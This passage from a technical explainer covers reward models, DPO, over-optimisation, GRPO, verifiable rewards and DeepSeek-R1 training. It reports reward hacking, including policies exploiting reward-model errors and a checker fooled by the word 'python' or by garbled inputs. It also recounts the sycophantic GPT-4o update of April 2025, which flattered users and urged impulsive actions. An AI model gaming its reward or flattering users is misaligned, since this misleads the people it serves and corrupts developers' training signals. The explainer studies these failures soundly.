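The reward model predicted the choices of the raters it was trained on 72.4 percent of the time, and those of other raters 69.6 percent of the time. The raters agreed with one another at a similar rate, 72.6 percent. The reward signal still depends on what raters are told to value. Ouyang and colleagues had raters put helpfulness first during training, even when a user asked for something potentially harmful, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation.

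### From comparisons to a score

A reward model is typically a copy of the SFT model whose last layer produces a single number $r(x,y)$ instead of token probabilities. The Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952, connects the scores of two answers to the chance that a rater prefers the first:

$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}}=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

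Equal scores mean even odds. With a gap of 1, the higher-scoring option has a predicted 73 percent chance of being preferred. The chance rises to 88 percent with a gap of 2 and 95 percent with a gap of 3. Chess ratings work the same way, and a gap of 1 corresponds to about 174 Elo points.

Training picks the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. For a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, it minimises

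$$-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$$

If the reward model scores the preferred answer 1 point higher than the other, the loss is 0.31 and the gradient widens the gap with a strength of 0.27. If it scores the preferred answer 1 point lower, the loss is 1.31 and the strength is 0.73. The loss depends only on the gap between the two scores, so adding 100 to every score for a prompt doesn't change it, and a score of 2 has no meaning on its own. Ouyang and colleagues shifted the scores so that the human demonstrations averaged zero.

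Disagreement among raters shows up as a small gap. If 60 percent prefer a formal answer and 40 percent a casual one, the scores differ by $\ln 1.5\approx 0.41$. What the policy does with that gap depends on the KL penalty. Recall that the optimum, $\pi^*$, multiplies each reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales. With $Z(x)$ as the rescaling constant, the penalised objective becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*),\qquad \pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

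The first term on the right doesn't depend on the policy, and the KL divergence in the second reaches its minimum of zero when the policy equals $\pi^*$. Suppose the reference gives the formal and casual answers equal probability. With $\beta=1$, the optimal policy answers formally 60 percent of the time, matching the raters' split. Weakening the penalty to $\beta=0.1$ raises the odds of a formal answer to $1.5^{10}$, or about 58 to 1, so the optimal policy answers formally 98 percent of the time.

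### DPO: the same preferences without a reward model

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, read this result backwards. If every reward has a best policy, then every policy is the best one for some reward, and rearranging the formula for $\pi^*$ shows which:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The constant $Z(x)$ is a sum over all possible answers, which nobody can compute. It is the same for both answers to a prompt, however, so it cancels when Bradley–Terry subtracts one score from the other. What remains is a loss on the policy alone:

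$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains on a fixed dataset of comparisons, much as supervised fine-tuning trains on a fixed dataset of demonstrations. It needs no separate reward model and no sampling during training. Its gradient raises the log-probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one, and it weights a comparison more heavily when the policy's implied scores predict the rater's choice poorly.

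In the earlier example, answers A, B and C have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Suppose a rater prefers C to A. At the start of training the policy equals the reference, so both implied scores are zero. With $\beta=1$, DPO's push on the three logits is (−0.5, 0, +0.5). Imitating C would have pushed B's logit down as well, and a REINFORCE penalty on A would have pushed it up. DPO leaves it unchanged because the rater's comparison doesn't include B.

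DPO's loss depends only on how the probabilities of the two answers have changed relative to each other, so it falls even if the preferred answer becomes half as likely as before, as long as the rejected one becomes a tenth as likely. The lost probability then goes to answers that nobody compared. In tests with models of up to 6 billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found DPO better than PPO at controlling sentiment, and at least as good at summaries and single-turn dialogue. The two methods have the same optimum in theory, but on limited data they can produce different policies, because a reward model can score whatever the policy writes during training, while DPO learns only from the pairs in its dataset.

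### One score for a whole answer

InstructGPT's reward model scores each answer once, at the end of the episode, because raters compare whole answers and don't mark which sentences decided their preference. The model also trains on finished answers, so its score for half an answer would be a guess about text unlike its training data. Christiano and colleagues had a finer signal in 2017 because their network assigned a reward to every step and summed these rewards over the clip. In InstructGPT, only the KL penalty is applied at each token. PPO's value function, which Ouyang and colleagues initialized from the reward model's weights, is used to estimate which tokens raised or lowered the final score.

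The score is also less sensitive than human judgment to some differences. Stiennon and colleagues asked people to improve summaries with small edits and checked whether the reward model scored the edited versions higher. When an improvement made the summary shorter, human evaluators preferred the edited version 76.4 percent of the time, but the 6.7-billion-parameter reward model scored it higher only 62.6 percent of the time. A policy trained on that score can therefore raise it by writing longer summaries.

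### Over-optimisation

Every reward model has errors, and training a policy to maximise the score will favour answers whose scores are too high. Suppose a score is the true quality plus independent noise, both follow bell curves, and the noise has half the variance of the quality. An answer that scores 3 points above the mean then has an expected quality only 2 points above the mean. A third of the apparent gain is noise, but with this kind of error, more optimisation still improves quality.

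Stiennon and colleagues trained summarization policies against a reward model with progressively weaker KL penalties and asked people to judge the summaries. As the penalty weakened, quality rose and then fell, until the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human preferences. The reward model had been trained on a narrow range of summaries, and the policies had begun to produce text outside that range.

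Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect systematically. Because human labels would have cost too much, they used a fixed "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters to label 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels. They then optimised a policy against each proxy, using either PPO or best-of-$n$ sampling, and tracked the gold score. Best-of-$n$ sampling draws $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, without changing any weights.

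With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted to each setting, and this $\beta$ is unrelated to the KL penalty. Both curves rise, peak and fall. Taken literally, the best-of-$n$ formula puts the gold score back at its starting level at four times the KL divergence of the peak, and the RL formula at about 7.4 times. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula from data with $n$ up to 1,000 and then tested it successfully at 60,000.

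Larger proxy reward models and more comparisons raised the peak gold score, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. A larger policy gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence as a smaller policy's. The KL penalty had the same effect as stopping early and didn't improve the gold score at any given divergence. Gao and colleagues warned that this last result might depend on their training settings.

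The models in this study are from the GPT-3 era, so its constants are now mainly of historical interest. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that DPO and similar methods also over-optimise, even though they use no separate reward model. The RL formula fitted their win rates, as judged by GPT-4, with half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for answer length didn't prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

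Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. With $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$, the achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\;K\}}$$

The reasoning treats training as a search for the best of many random draws. The best of $n$ draws from a bell curve lies about $\sqrt{2\log n}$ standard deviations above the mean, and selecting it produces a KL divergence of about $\log n$. But $M$ comparisons cover at most $2M$ answers and provide no information about the rest. A KL budget larger than about $\log M$ therefore brings no further gain and risks over-optimisation. If the gain were exactly proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$, increasing the number of comparisons from a thousand to a million would raise the gain by only 41 percent.

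Aouad and colleagues tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For their smallest proxy, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2 percent of the variation in peak gain and $\log M$ explained 99.0, so those data can't distinguish the two. The square root fit better for the larger proxies. The experiments selected or reweighted existing samples, and it is still unknown whether the rule holds for a policy trained by RL on human judgments.

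### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A reward can also fail because people reward the wrong thing. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on several reward signals with different weights. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.

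A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, so the new signal looked useful on its own. But users sometimes give a thumbs-up to an answer because it agrees with them. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, though it described this as an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and OpenAI's account includes no experiment that isolates the effect of the buttons. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

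Before the release, the model generally did well on offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of prompts, but none of the evaluations used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Users also seemed to like it in an A/B test, which gives a new model to a small share of users and compares their reactions with everyone else's. That test relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as the new reward, so it was poorly suited to reveal a fault in that reward. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive user data, and later called this the wrong decision.

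By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear. The company changed the model's system prompt that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It then said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and let behaviour problems block a launch, even when user metrics look good.

### Testing a reward model

The most direct test of a reward model is to train a policy on it and have people judge the result, but this is expensive. Developers therefore use benchmarks of answers whose correct order they already know. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) has 1,865 prompts in six areas: factuality, precise instructions (such as avoiding the letter u), mathematics, safety, staying on topic, and questions with several right answers. In the first five, the reward model has to score one good answer above three bad ones, so random guessing gets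 25 percent. The sixth includes requests such as naming a colour of the rainbow. For these, the reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one without strongly preferring red to green, because a policy trained on it would learn that preference.

About 70 percent of the prompts came from real users and had not appeared in earlier benchmarks. Leading reward models scored roughly 20 points lower than on the first RewardBench. The best model averaged 84.1 but scored only 66.3 on precise instructions.

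Such scores are better at predicting how well a reward model chooses among answers than how well it works for training a policy. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 answers to questions from seven other benchmarks. The quality of the chosen answers correlated at 0.87 with the RewardBench 2 score. They then trained a policy with PPO on each of 17 reward models. Very poor reward models gave poor policies, but those scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 gave about equally good ones, provided they suited the policy. Reward models built from a different parent model than the policy often failed to improve it, even when they scored near the top. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) had earlier found that, among top reward models, higher scores on the first RewardBench correlated with worse results after RLHF.

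One reason is that best-of-$n$ uses only the order of the scores, while a policy gradient also uses their size. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) study reward variance, which is how much the scores vary across answers that the current policy is likely to give. For example, a reward model might give two typical answers 0.90 and 0.91 and give gibberish −1. It ranks all three correctly, but the policy never writes gibberish, so every advantage is close to zero and the policy barely learns. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as the variance to the power $-1/3$. A thousandfold drop in variance therefore raises this minimum time tenfold.

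The experiments used Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, and treated the scores of a strong reward model as the true reward. Some proxy rewards were trained on comparisons of the policy's own answers, and others on comparisons from an existing dataset. Another version of the true reward kept every ranking but moved the scores closer together. All rewards were on a common scale.

| Reward used for training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on the dataset's answers |
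|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy trained on the policy's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Proxy trained on half of each | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Proxy trained on the dataset's answers | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward, squeezed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The model learned much more slowly from the squeezed reward than from less accurate proxies. For the first couple of epochs (passes through the training prompts), training on one proxy raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward itself. After one epoch, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.51 with accuracy on the dataset's answers. These figures come from a handful of reward models, one of them built to be accurate but slow to learn from, so the negative correlation with accuracy does not establish a general rule. An average of variance and accuracy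 had the highest correlation with the gain, at 0.94.

Accuracy matters more the longer training runs. With the proxies, the true reward levelled off sooner and sometimes fell. In a second experiment with publicly available reward models, RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance and produced the largest rise in its own score for every policy, but it was too inaccurate for the true reward to rise as well. The best of the other reward models differed from policy to policy, so developers need to measure both accuracy and variance on answers from the policy they intend to train.

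## Automatically checked answers as a reward for capability, from 2024

Preference training teaches a model to give answers that people like. For tasks such as mathematics and coding, developers can instead train it to give correct answers, using a verifier to check them.

An automatic check like this remains reliable under much more optimisation than a learned score. A reward model gives every answer a graded score, so even a policy that already answers well can usually raise its score a little by exploiting the model's errors. A verifier that returns 0 or 1 already gives a correct answer the full reward, so the policy can exploit it only with wrong answers that the program accepts. These are usually much rarer than answers that a reward model slightly overrates.

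*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The company trained R1-Zero on rule-based checks for 10,400 steps. In the last stage of training R1, the successor to R1-Zero, the company used learned preference rewards for only the final 400 of 1,700 steps, because it found that using them for longer could lead to reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task as intended.

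But automatic checks cover very little. Guo and colleagues left proofs out of their mathematics data because it is hard to determine whether a proof is correct. Checking the final answer also does not test whether the reasoning is sound or readable.

### GRPO step by step

*DeepSeekMath* (2024), an earlier paper from DeepSeek, introduced GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which needs no value function. One update works as follows:

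1. The current policy writes a group of $G$ answers to a question.
2. The grader gives each answer a reward $r_i$.
3. The software subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

4. Every token in answer $i$ gets the advantage $A_i$, and PPO's clipped objective turns it into a gradient.
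5. The loss also includes a KL penalty.

Suppose 2 of 8 answers are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25\times0.75}=0.433$. Each correct answer gets an advantage of $0.75/0.433=+1.73$ and each wrong one gets −0.58.

| Correct answers out of 8 | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
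| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

Dividing by the standard deviation gives rare successes more weight. For very large groups, GRPO weights a question with success rate $p$ by $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, compared with 1 for ordinary RL and $1/p$ for imitation. GRPO's weight is 2 at a success rate of 50 percent and about 10 at 1 percent. With groups of 8, the weight at 1 percent is only about 2.6, because most groups contain no correct answer.

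GRPO also averages the loss over the tokens of each answer, so each token of a wrong 10,000-token answer gets a tenth of the penalty of a token in a wrong 1,000-token answer. A variant called Dr. GRPO removes both this averaging and the division by the standard deviation.

The *DeepSeekMath* run used about 144,000 questions, with 64 answers to each. The resulting 7-billion-parameter model solved 88.2 percent of GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and 51.7 percent of the harder MATH benchmark. A reward model still supplied the rewards, but its training labels came from automatic checks of the answers.

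GRPO's main advantage over PPO is that it needs less compute. Guo and colleagues compared the two on MATH and found that PPO did considerably worse with a common default setting, but nearly as well after tuning. They add that a value function is hard to train on long reasoning, because the final reward is hard to predict from a partial answer that the model may later revise.

### Tülu 3 and the name RLVR

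*Tulu 3* (2024) removed the reward model and named the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The verifier gave 10 points for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. About half of the roughly 30,000 prompts were mathematics problems from GSM8K and MATH, and the rest were instructions with constraints that a program can check. *Tulu 3* used PPO with a KL penalty to train a model that had already gone through SFT and DPO.

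Test-set accuracy rose for all three kinds of prompt. Adding a reward model's scores to the verifier's gave worse results than using the verifier alone. Over-optimisation still occurred. When the team weakened the KL penalty, the model moved further from its starting point and its average score over all benchmarks usually fell. A verifier checks only some tasks, so training can still damage the model's other abilities.

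### o1 and DeepSeek-R1

OpenAI released o1 in September 2024. The company reported that o1's accuracy kept rising with more RL and with more time to reason before answering, but it didn't publish the reward or the algorithm. *DeepSeek-R1* appeared four months later and described the reward and algorithm used to train R1, a model with similar scores. On AIME 2024, an American school competition, R1 scored 79.8 percent and the December version of o1 scored 79.2 percent.

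R1-Zero started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a pretrained model with 671 billion parameters, and skipped SFT. The prompt told the model to put its reasoning inside one pair of tags and its answer inside another. The reward was the sum of two equally weighted parts. The accuracy part compared a boxed final answer with the reference solution, or ran code against test cases, and the format part checked the tags. At each training step, the model generated 16 answers to each of 32 questions.

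Over the run, accuracy on AIME rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. Taking the most common of 16 answers to each problem raised the final figure to 86.7 percent. On the hardest level of MATH, accuracy rose from about 55 to 90 percent. The answers also became much longer, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent. The reward gave no credit for length or reflection itself, but long, reflective answers were presumably correct more often, so the update reinforced them.

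This behaviour probably came partly from pretraining. Guo and colleagues note that the pretraining data contained a lot of mathematics and code, and that some web pages included answers written by OpenAI models. The pretrained model could already solve some AIME problems, so RL had correct answers to reinforce.

The KL penalty and the clip both constrained the policy only loosely. The team replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps, so the penalty did not keep the model close to its starting point throughout training. In R1's first RL stage, they set the clip parameter $\varepsilon$ to 10, compared with PPO's usual 0.2. They report that lower values cut off the gradient for many tokens and hurt performance, while higher values can make training unstable.

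Guo and colleagues say they did not use learned reward models on reasoning tasks because these models are prone to reward hacking in large-scale RL, and because retraining them takes a lot of compute and complicates the process. As evidence of hacking, they show a run with their helpfulness reward model in which the reward rises while performance on Codeforces, a programming competition site, falls.

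R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. The team therefore began R1's training with SFT on a few thousand cleaned-up solutions, then alternated between RL and SFT. Comparing the scores after each stage shows what the model learned from each signal. IFEval tests whether a model follows checkable instructions, and AlpacaEval 2.0 uses a model judge to estimate which answers people would prefer.

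| Model and latest stage | AIME 2024 | IFEval | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero: RL with checks only | 77.9 | 46.6 | 24.7 |
| R1 after first SFT | 59.0 | 71.7 | 50.1 |
| R1 after RL with checks | 74.0 | 72.0 | 55.8 |
| R1 after SFT on 800,000 examples | 78.1 | 78.1 | 62.1 |
| Final R1: RL with checks and preference rewards | 79.8 | 83.3 | 87.6 |

Reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers added 15 points on AIME and about 6 on AlpacaEval. The final stage, which used preference rewards, added less than 2 points on AIME and more than 25 on AlpacaEval.

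### Groups that teach nothing

If the answers in a group are all correct or all wrong, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The group then contributes nothing to learning, although generating it took as much compute as any other. At a success rate of 1 percent, the chance that all 8 answers are wrong is $0.99^8$, or 92 percent. It is still 85 percent with 16 answers and 53 percent with 64. Easy questions have the same problem, since at a success rate of 90 percent, 43 percent of groups of 8 are entirely correct. More questions become easy as the model improves, so a fixed set becomes less useful over the run.

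Developers can filter questions by difficulty before training by sampling several answers to each from the starting model and keeping the questions it solves only sometimes. Success rates change as the model learns, so many systems also filter during training. DAPO, a 2025 variant of GRPO, uses dynamic sampling, which discards groups of answers with identical rewards and draws more questions until the batch is full. Hard questions require a lot of sampling. At a success rate of 1 percent, the model must generate about 13 groups of 8, or roughly 100 answers, to produce one usable group.

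Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, tested a version that uses less compute because it drops groups whose answers all received the same reward and doesn't replace them. They also permanently removed any question that the model had solved at least 90 percent of the time. Each change raised the predicted plateau in performance.

Filtering saves compute but doesn't help with questions the model never solves. For those, developers can warm-start the model with SFT. Raising the success rate from 1 to 10 percent increases the share of usable 8-answer groups from 8 to 57 percent. R1's first SFT stage had this effect, although it was meant to improve readability. After training on a few thousand examples, the model scored 59.0 percent on AIME, while R1-Zero had started RL at 15.6 percent.

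### When the checker is wrong

A false positive is a wrong answer that the checker accepts, and a false negative is a correct answer that it rejects. False positives matter most on hard questions. Suppose a model succeeds in 1 percent of attempts and the checker accepts 1 percent of wrong answers. Out of 10,000 attempts, 100 are correct and 9,900 are wrong. The checker accepts about 99 of the wrong answers, so about half of the rewarded answers are wrong. At a success rate of 50 percent, the same checker would reward about 50 wrong answers and 5,000 correct ones.

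Filtering doesn't remove these errors. A question that the model never solves should be filtered out, but a single false positive keeps it in. In a group of 8 answers, that wrong answer gets an advantage of +2.65.

How much harm this does depends on which wrong answers the checker accepts. If it errs at random, each wrong answer has an expected reward of 0.01. That is below the overall average of 0.02, so training still makes wrong answers less likely on average and correct answers more likely. Suppose instead that the checker always accepts one particular wrong answer, which the model gives 1 percent of the time, and rejects all the others. The error rate is practically the same, but that answer now gets the same reward as the correct one.

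Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies in *Checking the Checkers* and found that this distinction mattered more than the error rate. In one experiment they describe, a checker for arithmetic problems also accepted any answer containing the word "python". The model trained with it solved 0.6 percent of problems, compared with 85.6 percent when trained with a clean checker. When the word worked only half the time, the model didn't learn to exploit it.

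When rule-based checkers make mistakes, they mostly reject correct answers. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three common mathematics checkers on answers that GPT-4o had labelled. More than 99 percent of the accepted answers were correct, but the checkers rejected 14 percent of correct answers on average. A rule may fail to match "3 hours" with "180 minutes", for example. *TinyV* (2025) traced most false negatives to ordinary language in the model's answer or the reference answer. The problem grew with stronger models, which solve questions whose answers are harder to compare.

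Which answers a checker accepts also depends on how it is configured. In an audit that Gupta and Joshi cite, four setups of widely used checkers accepted between 53.8 and 95.2 percent of the same set of equivalent answers. One setup also accepted answers that were off by one whenever the reference answer was 10,000 or more.

**Unit tests.** Tests for code tend to err by accepting incorrect programs, because a program can pass a few tests and still contain a bug. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) trained models from three families on tests that were too lenient. The share of reward that went to false positives didn't grow on average in any family. In one run, though, close to half of the wrongly granted reward went to programs with real bugs. These were concentrated in tasks that the researchers could identify in advance by analysing the code, a pattern that an average error rate would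 have hidden.

A language model used as a checker can recognise equivalent answers that rules miss, but it is easier to fool. Gupta and Joshi report that, on 500 MATH problems, a rule-based checker had 10.4 percent false negatives and no false positives, while a model-based checker had 16.2 percent false negatives and 33.6 percent false positives.

Huang and colleagues combined rule-based and model-based checking by having a small model re-examine only the answers that the rules rejected. This raised the trained policy's average score from 55.0 to 57.3 and lengthened training by about a quarter. When they fine-tuned the small model to be a better checker, it became more accurate on labelled examples, but the policy learned to exploit it and reached only 55.6. Inputs such as empty characters and garbled text could fool all the checkers that wrote out their reasoning. A checker that output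 only a verdict was much harder to fool, and the policy didn't exploit it in training.

*Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) found that a strong model-based checker matters most when answers are hard to compare with fixed rules, and that the choice of checker made less difference for questions with plain numerical answers.

### How much noise training tolerates

When a checker's errors are random, researchers summarise its quality as $J$, the share of correct answers it accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts. If the advantage is the reward minus the group mean, random errors multiply the average update by $J$. On the 500 MATH problems, $J$ was about 0.90 for the rule-based checker and 0.50 for the model-based one.

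*Rate or Fate?* (2026) predicts that training still works, but more slowly, when $J$ is positive, stalls when $J$ is zero, and makes the model worse when $J$ is negative. Experiments on code generation broadly agreed. At a fixed $J$, false positives often did more damage than false negatives. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) provides weaker evidence on this point. The best unit-test reward during training was 0.878 with 5 percent false negatives and 50 percent false positives, and 0.896 with the rates swapped. Nearly all these runs used a single random seed, and the paper says the differences don't establish a general preference for one kind of error over the other.

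$J$ doesn't fully predict how well training works. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment that flipped the rewards for 40 percent of the questions, which makes $J$ equal to 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0 percent on MATH, compared with 75.9 percent without noise. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30 percent flipped, even though $J$ was higher, at 0.4.

When a reference answer is wrong, the checker rewards the same wrong answer every time. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) replaced some reference answers with the model's own most frequent wrong answer. Qwen tolerated this for up to 70 percent of mathematics and science questions. At 50 percent, Qwen did worse on graph problems and Llama did worse on mathematics and science. Llama learned the wrong answers almost as fast as the right ones. Qwen's mathematics results may not carry over to other models, because some Qwen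 models improve at mathematics even with random rewards.

*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that earlier work overstated the tolerance for wrong labels because some of the labels counted as wrong were right. According to Gupta and Joshi, 16.4 percent of the labels that the study itself had built from a model's wrong answers were in fact right. When the labels were carefully checked to make sure they were wrong, accuracy was clearly lower than with clean labels, and five newer algorithms, including DAPO and Dr. GRPO, did no better than GRPO.

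Developers can also correct the reward for the checker's known error rates. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) added two such corrections to group-based training and reported gains with both artificial and real errors. They estimated the false-negative rate during training by having a second checker reconsider some rejected answers. However, a correction based on overall error rates can't stop a policy from exploiting a particular loophole.

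Before training, developers can test a checker on answers they know to be right or wrong, but they need to repeat the test as the policy changes. Gupta and Joshi report that one checker that worked without reference answers rejected 68 percent of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17 percent of a stronger model's. It also rejected 49 percent of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems, compared with 0.6 percent for the easiest. These false negatives remove training signal where it is scarcest, because a group of answers to a hard question may include only one correct answer.

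### How gains scale with compute

R1-Zero took about 101,000 GPU-hours. Khatri and colleagues put this at 3.75 percent of the compute for pretraining, and they note that OpenAI increased its RL compute more than tenfold from o1 to o3. To learn what such increases buy, they spent over 400,000 GPU-hours on experiments, mostly with an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems. They describe the success rate $R$ after compute $C$ with a curve that rises and then levels off:

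$$R(C)=R_0+\frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\mathrm{mid}}/C)^B}$$

Here $R_0$ is the starting success rate, $A$ is the ceiling, $C_{\mathrm{mid}}$ is the compute needed to reach half of the possible gain, and $B$ sets the steepness. Going from half of the gain to 90 percent of it takes nine times the compute if $B$ is 1 and three times if $B$ is 2.

The ScaleRL recipe combined the best choices. In a run of 100,000 GPU-hours, a curve fitted to the first half closely predicted the second half. Many algorithmic details, including how to normalise advantages, mainly affected how fast a run approached its ceiling, but a few raised the ceiling itself. In one comparison, computing the model's final layer at higher numerical precision raised the ceiling, $A$, from 0.52 to 0.61, while repeated runs of the same recipe differed by about 0.02. Allowing longer answers slowed early progress but raised the ceiling. A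 larger model overtook the 8-billion-parameter model using a sixth of the RL compute.

The success rates came from 1,000 held-out questions in the same collection as the training questions, so the curve mainly predicts performance on similar problems. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested predictions more widely. They fitted Khatri and colleagues' curve and a straight line in the logarithm of compute to the first 200 steps of two runs with Qwen3-14B-Base. The straight line is the pattern Meta reported for its model Muse Spark in April 2026. They then continued the runs to step 350, nearly twice the compute.

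Both fitted the first 200 steps almost perfectly. After that, a run on mathematics alone stayed closer to the straight line, while a run on mathematics and code levelled off. Predictions were good for mathematics and less reliable for coding and planning. Training on mathematics also lowered scores on some other tasks. Researchers disagree about whether it widens the range of problems a model can solve when given many attempts.

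The results of RL also depend on the starting model. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found that a lower pretraining loss strongly predicts a higher success rate after a given amount of RL. It also found that pretraining loss predicts this success rate better than it predicts the score before RL.

These curves apply only if training stays stable. Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, trained Qwen and Phi models with five common recipes, including GRPO, DAPO and GRPO with a KL penalty. With each recipe, accuracy rose and then dropped abruptly. They attribute the collapse to the model concentrating on a single way of solving problems, and report that training on several solution methods per question prevented it. ScaleRL ran for 7,400 steps without collapsing, but a curve fitted to the early part of a less stable run would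 not predict a collapse.

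## The dispute over what imitation can teach, 2025 to 2026

DeepSeek alternated between SFT and RL when it trained R1, so R1's scores don't show how far imitation alone could have gone. Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) compared the two methods directly in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, which appeared the same month as R1. They trained a model under one rule and tested it under a different rule stated in the prompt.

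### The original claim

In one task, a card game, the model had to combine the numbers on four playing cards into a formula that equals 24. The jack, queen and king counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. The other task was to navigate through street views, using compass directions such as "northeast" in training and relative ones such as "slightly left" in the test. Chu and colleagues first fine-tuned Llama-3.2-Vision-11B on demonstrations, then trained that checkpoint further with either PPO or more SFT, at equal estimated compute. The table gives the percentage of card puzzles solved and the percentage of correct navigation steps under the changed rule.

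| Task | Shared starting point | After more SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards as text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Cards as images | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Navigation as text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Navigation as images | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |

In every row, SFT lost more than RL gained. RL gained more when the images changed and the rule stayed the same. After training on black suits, accuracy on red suits rose from 23.6 to 41.2 percent with RL and fell to 13.7 percent with SFT. After training in New York, success on routes in nine cities rose from 16.7 to 77.8 percent with RL and fell to 11.1 percent with SFT. That test had only 18 routes, so these percentages represent 3, 14 and 2 successful routes.

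RL uses much of its compute to generate answers. By Chu and colleagues' formula, a training token in the card game took three times as much compute under RL as under SFT, so with equal compute the SFT model trained on about three times as many tokens, always with the same rule in the prompt. Another difference was that the RL model received messages from a verifier after failed attempts and could try again. RL improved performance under the new rule by 0.48 points when the model had one attempt and by 5.99 points when it had ten. Chu and colleagues also ran SFT on transcripts that included mistakes and verifier messages, but performance under the new rule still fell.

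RL could not replace SFT in these experiments. Without the initial SFT, every RL run on the card game failed, because the model wrote long, unstructured answers that the verifier could not use.

### Varied prompts and written-out reasoning

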